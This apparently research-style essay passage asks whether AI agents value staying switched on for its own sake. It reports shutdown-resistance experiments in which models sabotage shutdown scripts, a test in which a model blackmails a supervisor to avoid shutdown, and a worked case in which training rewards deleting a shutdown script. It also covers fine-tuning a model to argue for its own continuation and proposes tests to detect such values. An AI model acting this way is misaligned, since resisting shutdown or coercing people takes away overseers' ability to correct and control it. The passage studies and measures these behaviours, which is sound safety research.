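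These experiments show why it is hard to tell whether a goal is an end in itself from the planning done to achieve it. Suppose a mail robot had often been rewarded after setting itself the goal of staying switched on. It might set that goal again when it had no letters left, then think of a new way to outwit the technician. It would meet the first two criteria, yet the goal would have only a cached value. If staying on kept bringing no reward and the robot kept learning, it would eventually stop choosing that goal. If staying on had instead become an acquired reward, the goal would remain attractive.

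The players were people whose goals in the game were coloured states. The experiments do not show that any person or artificial agent selects survival as a goal in this way.

### Training behaviour without installing ends

A sceptic could reply that training shapes what an agent does without giving it any ends. A reward strengthens whatever led to it, but a trained network need not represent the reward or try to obtain it. On this view, a robot that rolls away from the technician has only acquired a tendency to do so, just as a person acquires a tendency to turn left on the way to work through practice.

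The CoinRun result supports part of this reply. The agents received rewards only for reaching coins but did not end up pursuing them, so a reward of *b* for running would not guarantee an agent that pursues running. The calculation with 10*b* applies to an agent that maximises its reward, but a trained network might have learned only to keep its balance or stay away from technicians.

But the reply is less convincing as a claim that training never produces ends. The agents in the key experiment found their way to useless keys through mazes they had never seen, which is hard to explain as a set of fixed reactions. Langosco and colleagues proposed making this judgement more precise by comparing how likely a path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal and if it were following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999 for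 a path to the wrong square and 0.07 for a path that got stuck. They acknowledge that the results depend on which goals are considered plausible beforehand, and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds.

Suppose an agent kept finding new ways to stay on long after every other reward had stopped, and while it was still learning. A sceptic could call this a very general tendency to keep itself running, but would then predict the same choices as someone who said the agent valued staying on as an end in itself.

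## Where language-model agents could hold a value for continuing

Most of the agents described so far were small enough for researchers to read their stored values directly. Language-model agents are harder to inspect. Each is built around a large network that first learns to predict human text and then acts by writing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of what it writes is reasoning, and some is commands that other software carries out. Developers train the network further with rewards. In the simplest case, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no reward for the steps along the way.

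If such an agent has a stored value for running, some part of it must hold that value. The finished agent usually has no critic, which would be the obvious part to check.

### A critic that developers throw away

PPO, the algorithm that trained the hopping and curious agents, is also a standard way of training language models. The language model is the actor, and a second network of about the same size is the critic. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic estimates a value for every position in the text, and that developers keep retraining it so its estimates keep up with the changing language model. The reward comes only at the end, and developers usually leave it undiscounted, so the critic's target at every token is the final reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a well-trained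 critic's value is therefore roughly the probability that the answer will be right.

This differs from the value stored by an agent that earned 1 on every step, which rose with the time the agent had left. A language model with a 70 per cent chance of success has a value of 0.7 whether it has a hundred tokens to go or ten thousand. It has to be running to get the reward, but running for longer doesn't increase the reward.

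Let *r* be the final reward and $s_t$ the prompt plus everything the model wrote before token *t*. In the undiscounted setting that Li and colleagues use, the training score for that token is

$$A_t = r - V(s_t).$$

A positive score makes the model more likely to write the same token in the same situation. At a position with a value of 0.7, a right answer scores 0.3 and a wrong one scores −0.7.

Developers normally discard the critic when training ends, along with any value it had stored for running. The language model keeps only the tendencies that the critic's scores helped to form.

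### Scoring answers against one another

Many developers now do without a critic altogether, partly because it roughly doubles the cost of training, according to Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. The usual alternative is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The language model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group takes the critic's place. In a group of *G* answers, the score for answer *i* is

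$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

If two of four answers are right, the average is 0.5, so every token in a right answer scores 0.5 and every token in a wrong one scores −0.5. The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards, which leaves the signs unchanged. Training uses the average once and doesn't store it. GRPO therefore isn't designed to do what the first premise says learning does, which is to give stored value to whatever reliably precedes reward. It strengthens what the model wrote in its better answers, and the model may or may not develop an estimate of value in the process.

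What a group can teach about carrying on depends on how its runs end.

| How the four runs go | Rewards | Scores | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are equally long and two succeed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | Whatever led to success, but not length |
| Two stop early and fail, two carry on and succeed | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Carrying on |
| Two stop early and succeed, two hit the time limit and fail | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | Stopping |
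| Two stop early, two carry on and all succeed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Neither |

When all the runs are equally long, "still running" is again a constant signal, so even a direct bonus for running would teach the model nothing. If each step earned *b* and every run lasted *T* steps, every reward and the average would rise by *bT*, and the scores would stay the same. If the runs differ in length, the bonus adds $b(T_i-\bar T)$ to the score of a run that lasts $T_i$ steps, where $\bar T$ is the average length. With a bonus of 0.01 per step and equal numbers of runs lasting 50 and 100 steps, the long runs would gain 0.25 and the short ones would lose 0.25.

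A PPO critic would learn to predict the bonus, so its value estimate at the start of a 100-step run would be higher by 1. But if every run lasted 100 steps, the bonus would not train the language model to prefer one action to another, and the extra value would be lost when the critic was discarded.

An agent could learn to resist shutdown from runs that a shutdown cuts short. Suppose it has to sort a mailbox, and halfway through it finds a script that is about to switch it off. In two runs it leaves the script alone and gets a reward of 0. In two others it deletes the script, finishes the job and gets a reward of 1. Group scoring gives a score of 0.5 to deleting the script and −0.5 to leaving it alone. A good critic would produce the same scores, because the chance of success just before the choice was 0.5. Once the script is gone, the critic's value rises to 1, which matches the final reward,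 so the remaining steps score 0. Group scoring gives those steps 0.5 too, so it also strengthens whatever the agent did after deleting the script.

With either method, the agent learns to delete a script that would keep it from finishing its task. If it had already sorted the mailbox and earned its 1 when the script appeared, all four runs would score 0 and it would learn nothing about what to do with the script. This training wouldn't stop the tendency to delete it from spreading to that case, just as Langosco and colleagues' maze agents went on collecting keys they couldn't use.

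Group scoring can also lengthen runs by accident. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions a variant, Dr. GRPO, that researchers introduced partly to stop answers from growing artificially long during training. The original formula divides each answer's score by its length, so a wrong answer with a score of −0.5 loses 0.005 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.0005 if it is 1,000 tokens long. If a model writes long answers for this reason, their length is not evidence about whether it values running.

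### A critic used as the reward

An agent can't normally accumulate stored value, because learning uses only the differences between estimates. Li and colleagues deliberately removed this protection. They trained a critic on maths problems, froze it, and then used the value it assigned to the end of each answer as the reward for further training, so that nobody had to check the answers. This is a real case of training turning a value into a reward, which is the step the argument from stored value needs.

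The language model stopped reasoning in response. The critic had tended to give lower values to longer answers when comparing answers to the same problem that were all right or all wrong (a correlation of −0.43 over 16,384 answers). The model could therefore raise its reward just by writing less.

Subtracting an estimate of the length effect did not solve the problem, because the model exploited whatever effect remained, in either direction. Li and colleagues then replaced the corrected value with 1 if it was above about 0.52 and 0 if it was below. Raising the value further above the threshold no longer increased the reward, and the model did as well as one trained by ordinary PPO with checked answers.

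The critic's reward had unintentionally favoured short runs. With a different bias, it could have favoured long ones. The model also received the critic's value only once per answer. If it had received the value at every step, it would have been rewarded for lingering in promising positions, like Marklund and colleagues' agent at the way station.

### Planning without a planning algorithm

PPO and GRPO are both model-free, since neither works out the consequences of an action before adjusting the network. But the network they train may choose its actions by planning.

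Suppose the mail robot trains in thousands of different offices and gets a floor plan at the start of each run. No stored preference for turning left would work in all of them. The robot earns more reward when its network reads the plan and works out a route, so training strengthens both abilities. The finished robot plans its route, although the algorithm that trained it never planned anything. If it then read that deliveries no longer earned reward, it could stop valuing them before making any unrewarded trips.

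Language models often plan in writing, and they can use facts they have just read. Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Chin adds that Anthropic tried such scenarios on 16 models from several companies, and had deliberately removed the less harmful ways for a model to reach its assigned goal. The threat depended on combining two facts from the emails, which is hard to explain as a response stored from earlier rewards. However, human fiction contains plenty of blackmail that a model could copy.

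We therefore can't tell from the algorithm's name whether an agent would keep valuing running after running stopped serving a purpose. But developers usually stop adjusting the network before people use it, so if training has left a tendency to keep running, that tendency can't then fade through unrewarded experience.

### Units that predict success

A language model trained without a critic may still contain estimates of how well it is doing. Choi and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's expected reward from its internal activity as it reads and answers a prompt. In tests on maths, coding, tool use and following instructions, the formula was competitive with a separate critic as large as the model, and often more accurate. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about expected reward, but these tests don't show that the model uses it.

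In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the activity in one layer of a language model, whether the model's answer would be right. The network needed fewer than 1 per cent of the layer's units to do this. Xu and colleagues call these units *value neurons*, by analogy with brain cells that track how much an animal can expect to gain.

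They then set the top 1 per cent of these units to zero, one layer at a time, and tested the model on MATH500, a set of maths problems. The intact model, a version of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, got 75.2 per cent of them right. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, after each intervention.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random units set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
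| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 |

Removing even these few units could have damaged the model more generally, so Xu and colleagues also tested its recall of facts with the layer 2 units switched off. Its score rose by 3.6 percentage points on one set of questions and fell by 3.0 on another, while its accuracy on a second set of maths problems fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent. This check is useful, but it doesn't cover layer 5, where switching off the units left the model barely able to solve a problem. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that a probe trained on other answers might pick out different units, and that some of the chosen units may matter only because their activity is unusually large.

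Another small group of units tracked changes in the chance of success, much like a temporal-difference error. One unit's activity rose sharply when the model found a key step in a problem and fell slightly when it made a mistake.

The experiments are good evidence that this model estimates whether it will succeed, and they suggest that its reasoning depends on the units involved. They don't show that it places any value on running. The probe learned from right and wrong answers, so it picked out units that predict right answers. In the mail robot, similar units might predict whether a letter will reach its recipient, and they would have nothing to predict once the bag was empty.

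*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) studied shutdown itself, in a much smaller model. The model had to choose between an answer that accepted a shutdown and one that kept a process running. Davaripour found the change in the model's internal activity that would most favour the answer that kept the process running, then pushed the activity in the opposite direction. In 136 shutdown scenarios not used to fit the method, this switched the model's answer to accepting the shutdown in only four, and in each of those only when the two options appeared in a particular order.

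All four scenarios concerned the model's own shutdown rather than another process's, which suggests that the direction might reflect a value the model places on continuing. But Davaripour chose the direction for its effect on the answer, so it may not correspond to a value that the model had stored.

### Shutdown scripts and ambiguous instructions

Schlatter and colleagues found that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown at high rates (88 to 95 per cent), but these rates depended heavily on the instructions, according to Thorstad's account of the 2026 version of their experiment. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when the prompt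 also gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Results also varied widely in earlier rounds of the experiment. Chin reports that in the first trials, in 2025, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one. Chin also gives a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction in October 2025, compared with 2 per cent in Thorstad's account. A single figure for how strongly a model resists shutdown therefore means little without the exact wording of the instructions.

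One reply to these results is that the models were trying to follow ambiguous instructions. They had been told to finish a list of problems and, as Thorstad points out, had no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt the work. The Google DeepMind team's success with clearer instructions supports this reading, since an agent that cared only about survival would have had the same reason to resist shutdown however the instructions were worded.

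Grok 4's results fit this explanation less well. If it had been unsure whether the shutdown was meant to interrupt its work, the instruction that settled this should have had a large effect, but resistance fell by only five points. Its resistance depended on whether it knew which instruction took priority. This still looks more like an agent weighing one order against another than one protecting its existence, but it doesn't rule out a weak preference for running that a firm enough order can outweigh.

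Thorstad is also cautious because Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which carrying on harmed nobody, and because most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models. The results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Palisade has since tested a robot instead of a simulated computer, and Chin reports that it too sometimes resisted, even when instructed to allow a shutdown.

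### Finishing the task

Researchers at Palisade suggested that resistance to shutdown may come from reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, according to Chin. This training mainly rewards right answers, so it may teach a model to get around obstacles to them, including some of its instructions. The agent that deleted the script to finish sorting its mailbox learned this way. To such an agent, a shutdown script is an obstacle like a missing file or a broken program, and the agent could remove it without valuing its own continued operation.

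This explanation and the argument from stored value start from the same training but predict different behavior. A tendency to finish tasks gives an agent no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done. It also doesn't easily explain why Palisade saw more resistance when models were told they would never be run again.

### Copying human text

A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing by and about people who don't want to die, and from stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. It could resist shutdown because characters in its position usually do.

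Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns in human data, since people protect their families and even strangers, or might be generally reluctant to harm other agents. A stored value for an agent's own running would not explain this behaviour, because an agent's reward in training depends on its own running, not another model's.

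Chin reports that Anthropic cut the rate of blackmail in its test from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. This shows that training on text about how an AI should behave can strongly affect what a model does under threat of shutdown. But the new training could have suppressed a tendency with a different origin, so the result doesn't prove that other text caused the blackmail.

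There is also some evidence that training with rewards contributes. Davaripour cites a 2023 study in which Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires. The more training the models had received from human feedback, the more they expressed a wish to avoid shutdown. The argument from stored value would predict this result, but a reward model that happened to favour humanlike answers would also produce it. The answers may also be weak evidence of how a model would act, because answering a questionnaire doesn't keep it running.

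### Training self-preservation in

A model can also learn to defend its own operation without any reward, through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers train it to reproduce example answers. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used SFT to give a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a habit of arguing for its own continuation.

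The researchers prepared three sets of 1,362 answers to the same questions. In the first set, the assistant argued for being kept running. In the second, it made the same case more explicitly, often in the first person. The third set removed the assistant's personal stake but kept the practical reasons, such as the loss of what it knew about a user. For example, when asked whether it wanted to go on answering questions, the assistant in the second set said that it did and that it strongly valued continuity. In the third set, it said only that continuity was useful.

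De la Fuente and Conmy then tested the models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement, migration and similar events. Another AI model, the judge, talked to each one for up to eight turns and scored its self-preservation from 1 to 10. The models trained on the explicit answers scored highest. In one scenario, such a model worked on a university help desk during a move to new accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model kept recommending that it stay available during the move. The judge gave this 8 out of 10, for open advocacy without refusal or deception.

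The training examples contained no rewards, so this model can't have learned to defend itself by storing value for states that came before reward. It still defended itself in situations it hadn't seen in training, which was the second criterion for an acquired end. Meeting this criterion is therefore weak evidence about where a preference for running came from. It may also be weak evidence that the model has such a preference, since the model had learned to produce arguments for staying on and the scenarios mostly tested whether it would produce them.

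De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test how long the self-preservation would last, but they did test this for a different trait. Other researchers had trained a larger model to accept impermanence, which made it less likely to kill or to copy itself elsewhere in simulated tests. Further training on unrelated examples undid up to 88 per cent of the improvement, but at most 39 per cent if the model had first read documents about the same outlook. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that later training can weaken a disposition even when the training is unrelated to it.

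### Holding on to a means

An agent can also start treating a means as an end during a single task, without further training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having four language models from 2024 each manage a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it had instructions to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. It was then supposed to sell the high-emission shares and return to its original goal.

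The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more of them kept it as a goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost unaffected after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. It never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest condition it sometimes failed to sell a few. The other models were also more likely to keep the old shares than to buy more.

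Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit-seeking rounds with filler of the same length, which suggests that the main problem was not losing track of an instruction far back in the text. When they replaced the agents' past replies with random strings, the agents did worse the more of these replies they had seen, as though they were copying their own earlier behaviour. The researchers treat this result as only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. They also advise against using the test to compare later models because it is too easy for them.

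The agents received no rewards during the simulation, and their networks didn't change, so they can't have stored a new value for profit the way the mail robot stored one for the mailroom. Their behaviour is closer to a habit without value, except that the repetitions were in the text each agent was reading and would be absent from a new conversation.

Something similar could make an agent keep running. An agent that has asked for the next task a thousand times has a thousand examples of continuing in its context and none of stopping. It might ask for another task after its work is done simply because that continues the pattern. Arike and colleagues did not test this, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results suggest that a capable model could resist the pattern if its instructions specified when to stop.

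## How to test whether an AI agent values running for its own sake

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may be acting from habit, an out-of-date value or some other cause. Shutdown experiments on AI agents don't distinguish between these explanations either, partly because the agents usually still have work to do. A better experiment would remove the value of everything an agent can do while it runs, then test whether it still gives something up to keep running.

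### The rat experiment with a robot in it

Suppose the mail robot earns 1 on every step, whether for letters, parcels or watering plants. The experiment has four steps.

1. **Train the robot on runs of different lengths.** Some mornings last ten steps and others two hundred. The robot has a battery gauge, and it can pay a toll (a negative reward) at a charging point to extend its run. If every run were equally long, it would have no chance to learn that running for longer brings more reward.
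2. **Remove the worth of everything the robot earns by running.** Letters, parcels and plants all stop bringing reward, but tolls still cost it something.
3. **Check that the removal worked.** Offer the robot each kind of job for a small toll. If it pays, it still wants that job.
4. **Offer the choice.** The robot can stop for free or pay a toll to carry on. The experimenters switch off learning and hide all scores, so that the test itself teaches the robot nothing.

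Without the toll, a planner with no reward left to gain values stopping and continuing equally, at 0, and might continue half the time by chance. With a toll of *k*, a robot that values continuing at *Q* continues only if *Q* is greater than *k*. If the toll is 1, the planner stops. A caching robot with a discount factor of 0.9 still has a stored value of 10, so it continues. A robot that gets an acquired reward of 0.2 for each step of running values continuing at 2, so it also continues.

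If the acquired reward were only 0.05 per step, continuing would be worth 0.5 and the robot would stop, even though it valued running for its own sake. Experimenters should therefore try a range of tolls, including very small ones. But accepting a large toll doesn't show that a robot values running for its own sake. The caching robot would accept a toll of up to 10, five times the most that the robot with an acquired reward of 0.2 would accept.

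In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a similar experiment to study compulsive behaviour. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, make the outcome worthless, and test both without feedback. They also argue that testing what caused a change requires a control copy whose history differs only in the suspected cause.

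For the mail robot, the control could be a robot trained on runs of the same lengths with the same total reward, but with all of the reward given on the first step, so that continuing to run never leads to reward. If the argument from stored value is right, the ordinary robot should give something up to keep running after devaluation, and the control should not. If both do, something else in their training is responsible.

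### Why every reward has to go

Experimenters with rats often devalue one of two foods and use the other to check that the rat is still hungry. Devaluing only one reward doesn't work when testing whether a robot values running, because running is a generalised reinforcer, backed by every reward the robot can earn. If only letters lost their value, a planner would still value continuing at 6.67, two thirds of the old value, and would sensibly accept the toll of 1.

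If experimenters devalue all of a robot's rewards, they have no other job left for comparison. A robot that stopped might have lost all motivation, as a full rat might press a lever less for any food. One solution is to offer two ways of stopping, one with a penalty and one without. A robot that still responds to penalties will choose the one without. The experimenters can also give the main test to an identical copy whose rewards still have their value, which should accept a penalty to keep running.

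The check in the third step has to be done on each agent separately. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that a group's average liking for a snack can fall because a few people like it less, while the rest still want it. They also excluded 16 of their 123 students who hadn't learned which picture went with which reward. A robot that hasn't learned which rewards running leads to has no reason to change its behaviour when those rewards lose their worth, so experimenters should also check that each robot has learned this.

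### Telling the robot and letting it find out

Researchers usually devalue a rat's food by making the rat ill after it eats in a cage with no lever. The equivalent for the robot would be a series of short runs that start at a recipient's door and end as soon as the robot hands over a letter for no reward. The robot would learn that deliveries are worthless, without having to choose between stopping and giving something up to continue.

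However, an experimenter can't take away running as they can a lever, so every worthless delivery is also an experience of running without reward. A robot that stores a separate value for each state would keep its old value for the charging point, but if it had a single estimate for running in general, the devaluation itself would lower that estimate. The test is therefore least reliable for agents that have learned about running in general, which are the kind that the argument from stored value depends on.

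Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling the robot in a memo that deliveries no longer earn anything, because the robot then doesn't have to make any unrewarded runs. A planner that can read will use the memo at once. But a purely model-free robot will keep paying for deliveries and so fail the check in the third step. Experimenters would then have to let it experience the change, even though that requires unrewarded runs. Schulz and Scheuber allow for both methods.

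OpenAI warns that language models can distrust claims in their context, such as those in a memo, which makes experiments that rely on these claims unreliable as measurements. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes changing a model's beliefs through training instead. Researchers train two copies of a model on articles and textbooks that imply opposite things about what a grader rewards, then compare the copies' behaviour.

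Researchers could train one copy of an agent on documents implying that work after a certain point earns no reward, and another copy on documents implying that it still does. Both copies would need the same amount of training, so that only the content of the documents differed. If only the copy that believes further work is rewarded gives something up to keep running, it is probably doing so for the reward. If both copies do, and a separate check confirms that their beliefs differ, then reward for further work is not the only reason.

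### A new way to keep running, and a long time without reward

Two further tests can help distinguish the remaining explanations. Each should use a fresh copy of the trained and devalued robot, so that one test doesn't affect the next.

The first of these tests gives the robot a new way to extend its run, such as a lever that recharges its battery. The robot has never pulled the lever, so it can't do so out of habit. A robot with an acquired reward for running should pull the lever once it works out what the lever does.

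A cached value could also lead the robot to use the lever, if the experimenters leave learning on and let it see its battery gauge. Suppose the robot has stored a value of 3.6 for a low battery and 10 for a full one. If it pulls the lever by chance, the temporal-difference error is 0.9 × 10 − 3.6, or 5.4. This makes it more likely to pull the lever again even though it no longer earns anything, just as the rats in Parkinson's experiment learned to press a new lever for the light.

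A robot might also fail to use the lever because it can't work out how. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for ability by placing an agent's performance on a scale from random behaviour (0) to the best it is capable of (1). Suppose a robot acting at random extends its run in 10 per cent of trials, while the trained robot does so in 90 per cent when asked to and 50 per cent when not asked. The trained robot's score is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5.

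Finding a new way to keep running is stronger evidence that an agent values running than repeating an old one. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of times a model measured a block as a sign of its commitment to a goal. But they note that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count doesn't distinguish deliberate persistence from habit.

In the other test, the experimenters switch learning on and keep the robot running for a long time without reward. A cached value will fade, but possibly very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent that could stop for a reward of 3 ran for 120 unrewarded steps before stopping when its discount factor was 0.9, and would run for about 58,000 with a discount factor of 0.999.

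Experimenters might not have to wait so long if they measure the highest toll the robot will pay at three evenly spaced times. Call these readings $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the value approaches some final level *L*, closing the same fraction of the gap in each interval, then

$$L=\frac{x_0x_2-x_1^2}{x_0+x_2-2x_1}.$$

Suppose the robot will pay up to 10 at first, 6.84 after 50 unrewarded steps and 4.93 after 100. The formula gives a final level of about 2, so the robot has an acquired reward of about 0.2 per step as well as a fading cached value. Readings of 10, 6.05 and 3.66 would give a final level of about 0, as expected if the robot has only a cached value. A neural network's values may not change this smoothly, so a surprising estimate would be a reason to continue the experiment.

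| What drives the agent | Pays to continue after full devaluation | Finds a new way to keep running | After long unrewarded experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, with no value on running itself | No | No | Still stops |
| Habit | Yes | No | Continues while it keeps repeating the action |
| Cached value | Yes, until experience corrects it | Sometimes | Stops, if it is still learning |
| Acquired reward for running | Yes, if the toll is low enough | Yes, if it is able to | Continues |

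The table assumes that each agent has only one of these causes. Devaluation separates the planner from the other three agents but does not distinguish those three from each other. Giving the agent a new way to keep running can reveal a habit, and long experience without reward can reveal a cached value. All three tests are necessary because an agent with a habit may persist as long as one with an acquired reward, and an agent with a cached value may be as inventive as one with an acquired reward. For example, an agent with a cached value may plan skilfully to stay on only because that goal has led to reward before.

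*Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) explains that researchers still disagree about whether a human habit depends on a stored value. If it does, the second and third rows of the table describe the same thing in people. In an AI agent with a simple learning rule, experimenters can read the rule to see whether it stores values.

### A detector for survival as an end

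Altman's Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol (UCIP) looks for a statistical pattern in a record of an agent's behaviour, instead of offering the agent choices. Altman built survival agents and task agents and placed them in a grid of 100 squares with a goal and a shutdown trap. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the record contained seven numbers for each step, including the agent's position, action and reward and whether it was still alive.

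A small network with eight hidden units then learned to represent these records. Each hidden unit is like a switch that the record pushes towards on or off. The network uses formulas from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. UCIP divides the hidden units into two halves and calculates the *entropy* of one half, which measures how uncertain its state is. Altman hypothesizes that valuing survival as an end produces a pattern that links the two halves more closely and so raises the entropy.

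With 30 runs for each kind of agent, UCIP classified every kind correctly. The average entropy was 0.381 higher for survival agents than for task agents. When Altman mixed the two objectives in different proportions, the entropy generally rose with the weight on survival (a correlation of 0.934).

Other results were much worse. UCIP wrongly flagged 40 per cent of runs by a control agent with highly varied behaviour and 40 to 75 per cent of runs by agents that mimicked a survival agent, above Altman's limit of 25 per cent for both. When Altman moved the test from the grid to a corridor without retraining the network, the difference in entropy disappeared (−0.035). A rerun in the original grid, with supposedly the same settings, gave a difference of 0.577 instead of 0.381.

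There is also a problem with the measure itself. Altman gives the energy of the hidden units for a particular observation *v* as

$$H(v)=-\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j-\Gamma\sum_j\sigma^x_j.$$

Here $a_j(v)$ is how strongly the observation pushes unit *j*, $h_j$ is that unit's state, and the term with Γ adds some quantum uncertainty to each unit. Every term involves only one unit, and none connects two. For a given observation, the units are therefore independent, and the entropy of half of them is just the sum of four separate entropies:

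$$S(v)=S_1(v)+S_2(v)+S_3(v)+S_4(v).$$

This formula can't measure how closely the two halves are linked, because they aren't linked at all. Each unit's entropy is highest when the observation pushes it neither way. At Altman's settings, the maximum is about 0.58 per unit, or 2.33 for four, and UCIP's threshold is 1.97. A high score therefore means that the observations push the units little in either direction, which could happen for many reasons unrelated to survival.

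Altman reports that simpler methods failed to separate the two kinds of agent, but one of them seems to have succeeded. An ordinary version of the network got a ranking score of 0.000. On this scale, 1 means that every survival agent scored higher than every task agent, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every survival agent scored lower. The network therefore separated the two kinds perfectly, though in reverse order, so the agents evidently behaved differently enough for a standard method to tell them apart.

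UCIP also measures only behaviour. If a survival agent and a task agent took the same actions and received the same rewards, their records would be identical and so would their scores. UCIP therefore can't do what it was designed to do, which is distinguish agents whose behaviour looks the same.

The results are better evidence about how Altman built the agents than about ends in general, because none of the agents came to value survival through learning. But agents with known objectives would be useful for checking the three tests in the table. One team could build some agents with an acquired reward of 0.2 per step and others with only a cached value, and a second team could use the tests to try to tell which were which.

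### Behaviour and internal probes together

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both an agent's behaviour and its internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal in grids of various sizes. In some grids it first had to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time.

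The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key.

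This resembles the maze agents that kept collecting surplus keys, but those agents had learned to do so from rewards in the same game. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B may associate keys with progress because of what it learned about games in training. A language model might similarly treat continuing to run as progress without having stored a value for it from reward.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. They located the model and the goal only roughly, and often missed walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be due to chance, but many of the model's apparent failures to pursue its goal may have been mistakes about where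 things were.

A similar probe could improve the test of running. An agent that gives something up to keep running after devaluation may value running for its own sake, or it may still expect reward. If the probe detected that expectation, it would show that the devaluation had failed, even if the agent said it had understood the memo.

Finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

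Schulz and Scheuber argue that experiments on the agent's internal workings are essential because devaluation tasks are simple and an agent can solve them in many ways. In their design, researchers silence the pathway that leads directly from a cue to a response. If the agent then stops working for a worthless outcome, a habit was probably responsible. Silencing the units that hold a stored value for running should likewise stop a caching agent from paying the toll, but it should not stop an agent with an acquired reward. Researchers would first have to find those units. The value units that others have found in language models predict right answers rather than the value of running.

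### Goals that remain after devaluation

Students in the snack experiments may have kept pressing because they wanted to take the food home or get a high score. A rat in a bare cage has few such reasons, but a language model may have many, such as following the original instructions, pleasing the user or being useful to the company. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that models in shutdown scenarios sometimes reasoned about what was good for the organisation instead of their own interests.

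Even a slight remaining reason to avoid shutdown could make an agent resist it strongly. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under certain assumptions, including that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button, it will reliably prevent the press if it even slightly prefers what it expects to happen without one. A toll helps because it outweighs slight preferences, but it can also hide a slight preference for running for its own sake.

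Experimenters can also offer to replace the agent. If a second system will finish the work, look after the user and keep all the records, an agent with only those goals has no reason to give anything up to keep running. But experimenters can't list every goal a language model might have, so a model that still gives something up could have a goal they missed.

A test can also make the opposite mistake, because an agent could value running for its own sake and still stop when told to. Thorstad's dog, for example, drops something disgusting from its mouth when asked, although it would prefer to eat it. The test should therefore present stopping and continuing as a free choice, never as an order.

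### Acting a part

Unlike a rat, a language model may give something up to keep running because it is copying characters it has read about. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking language models from other developers to predict the result from a description of the experiment. If they predict it correctly, the agent may only be continuing a familiar story.

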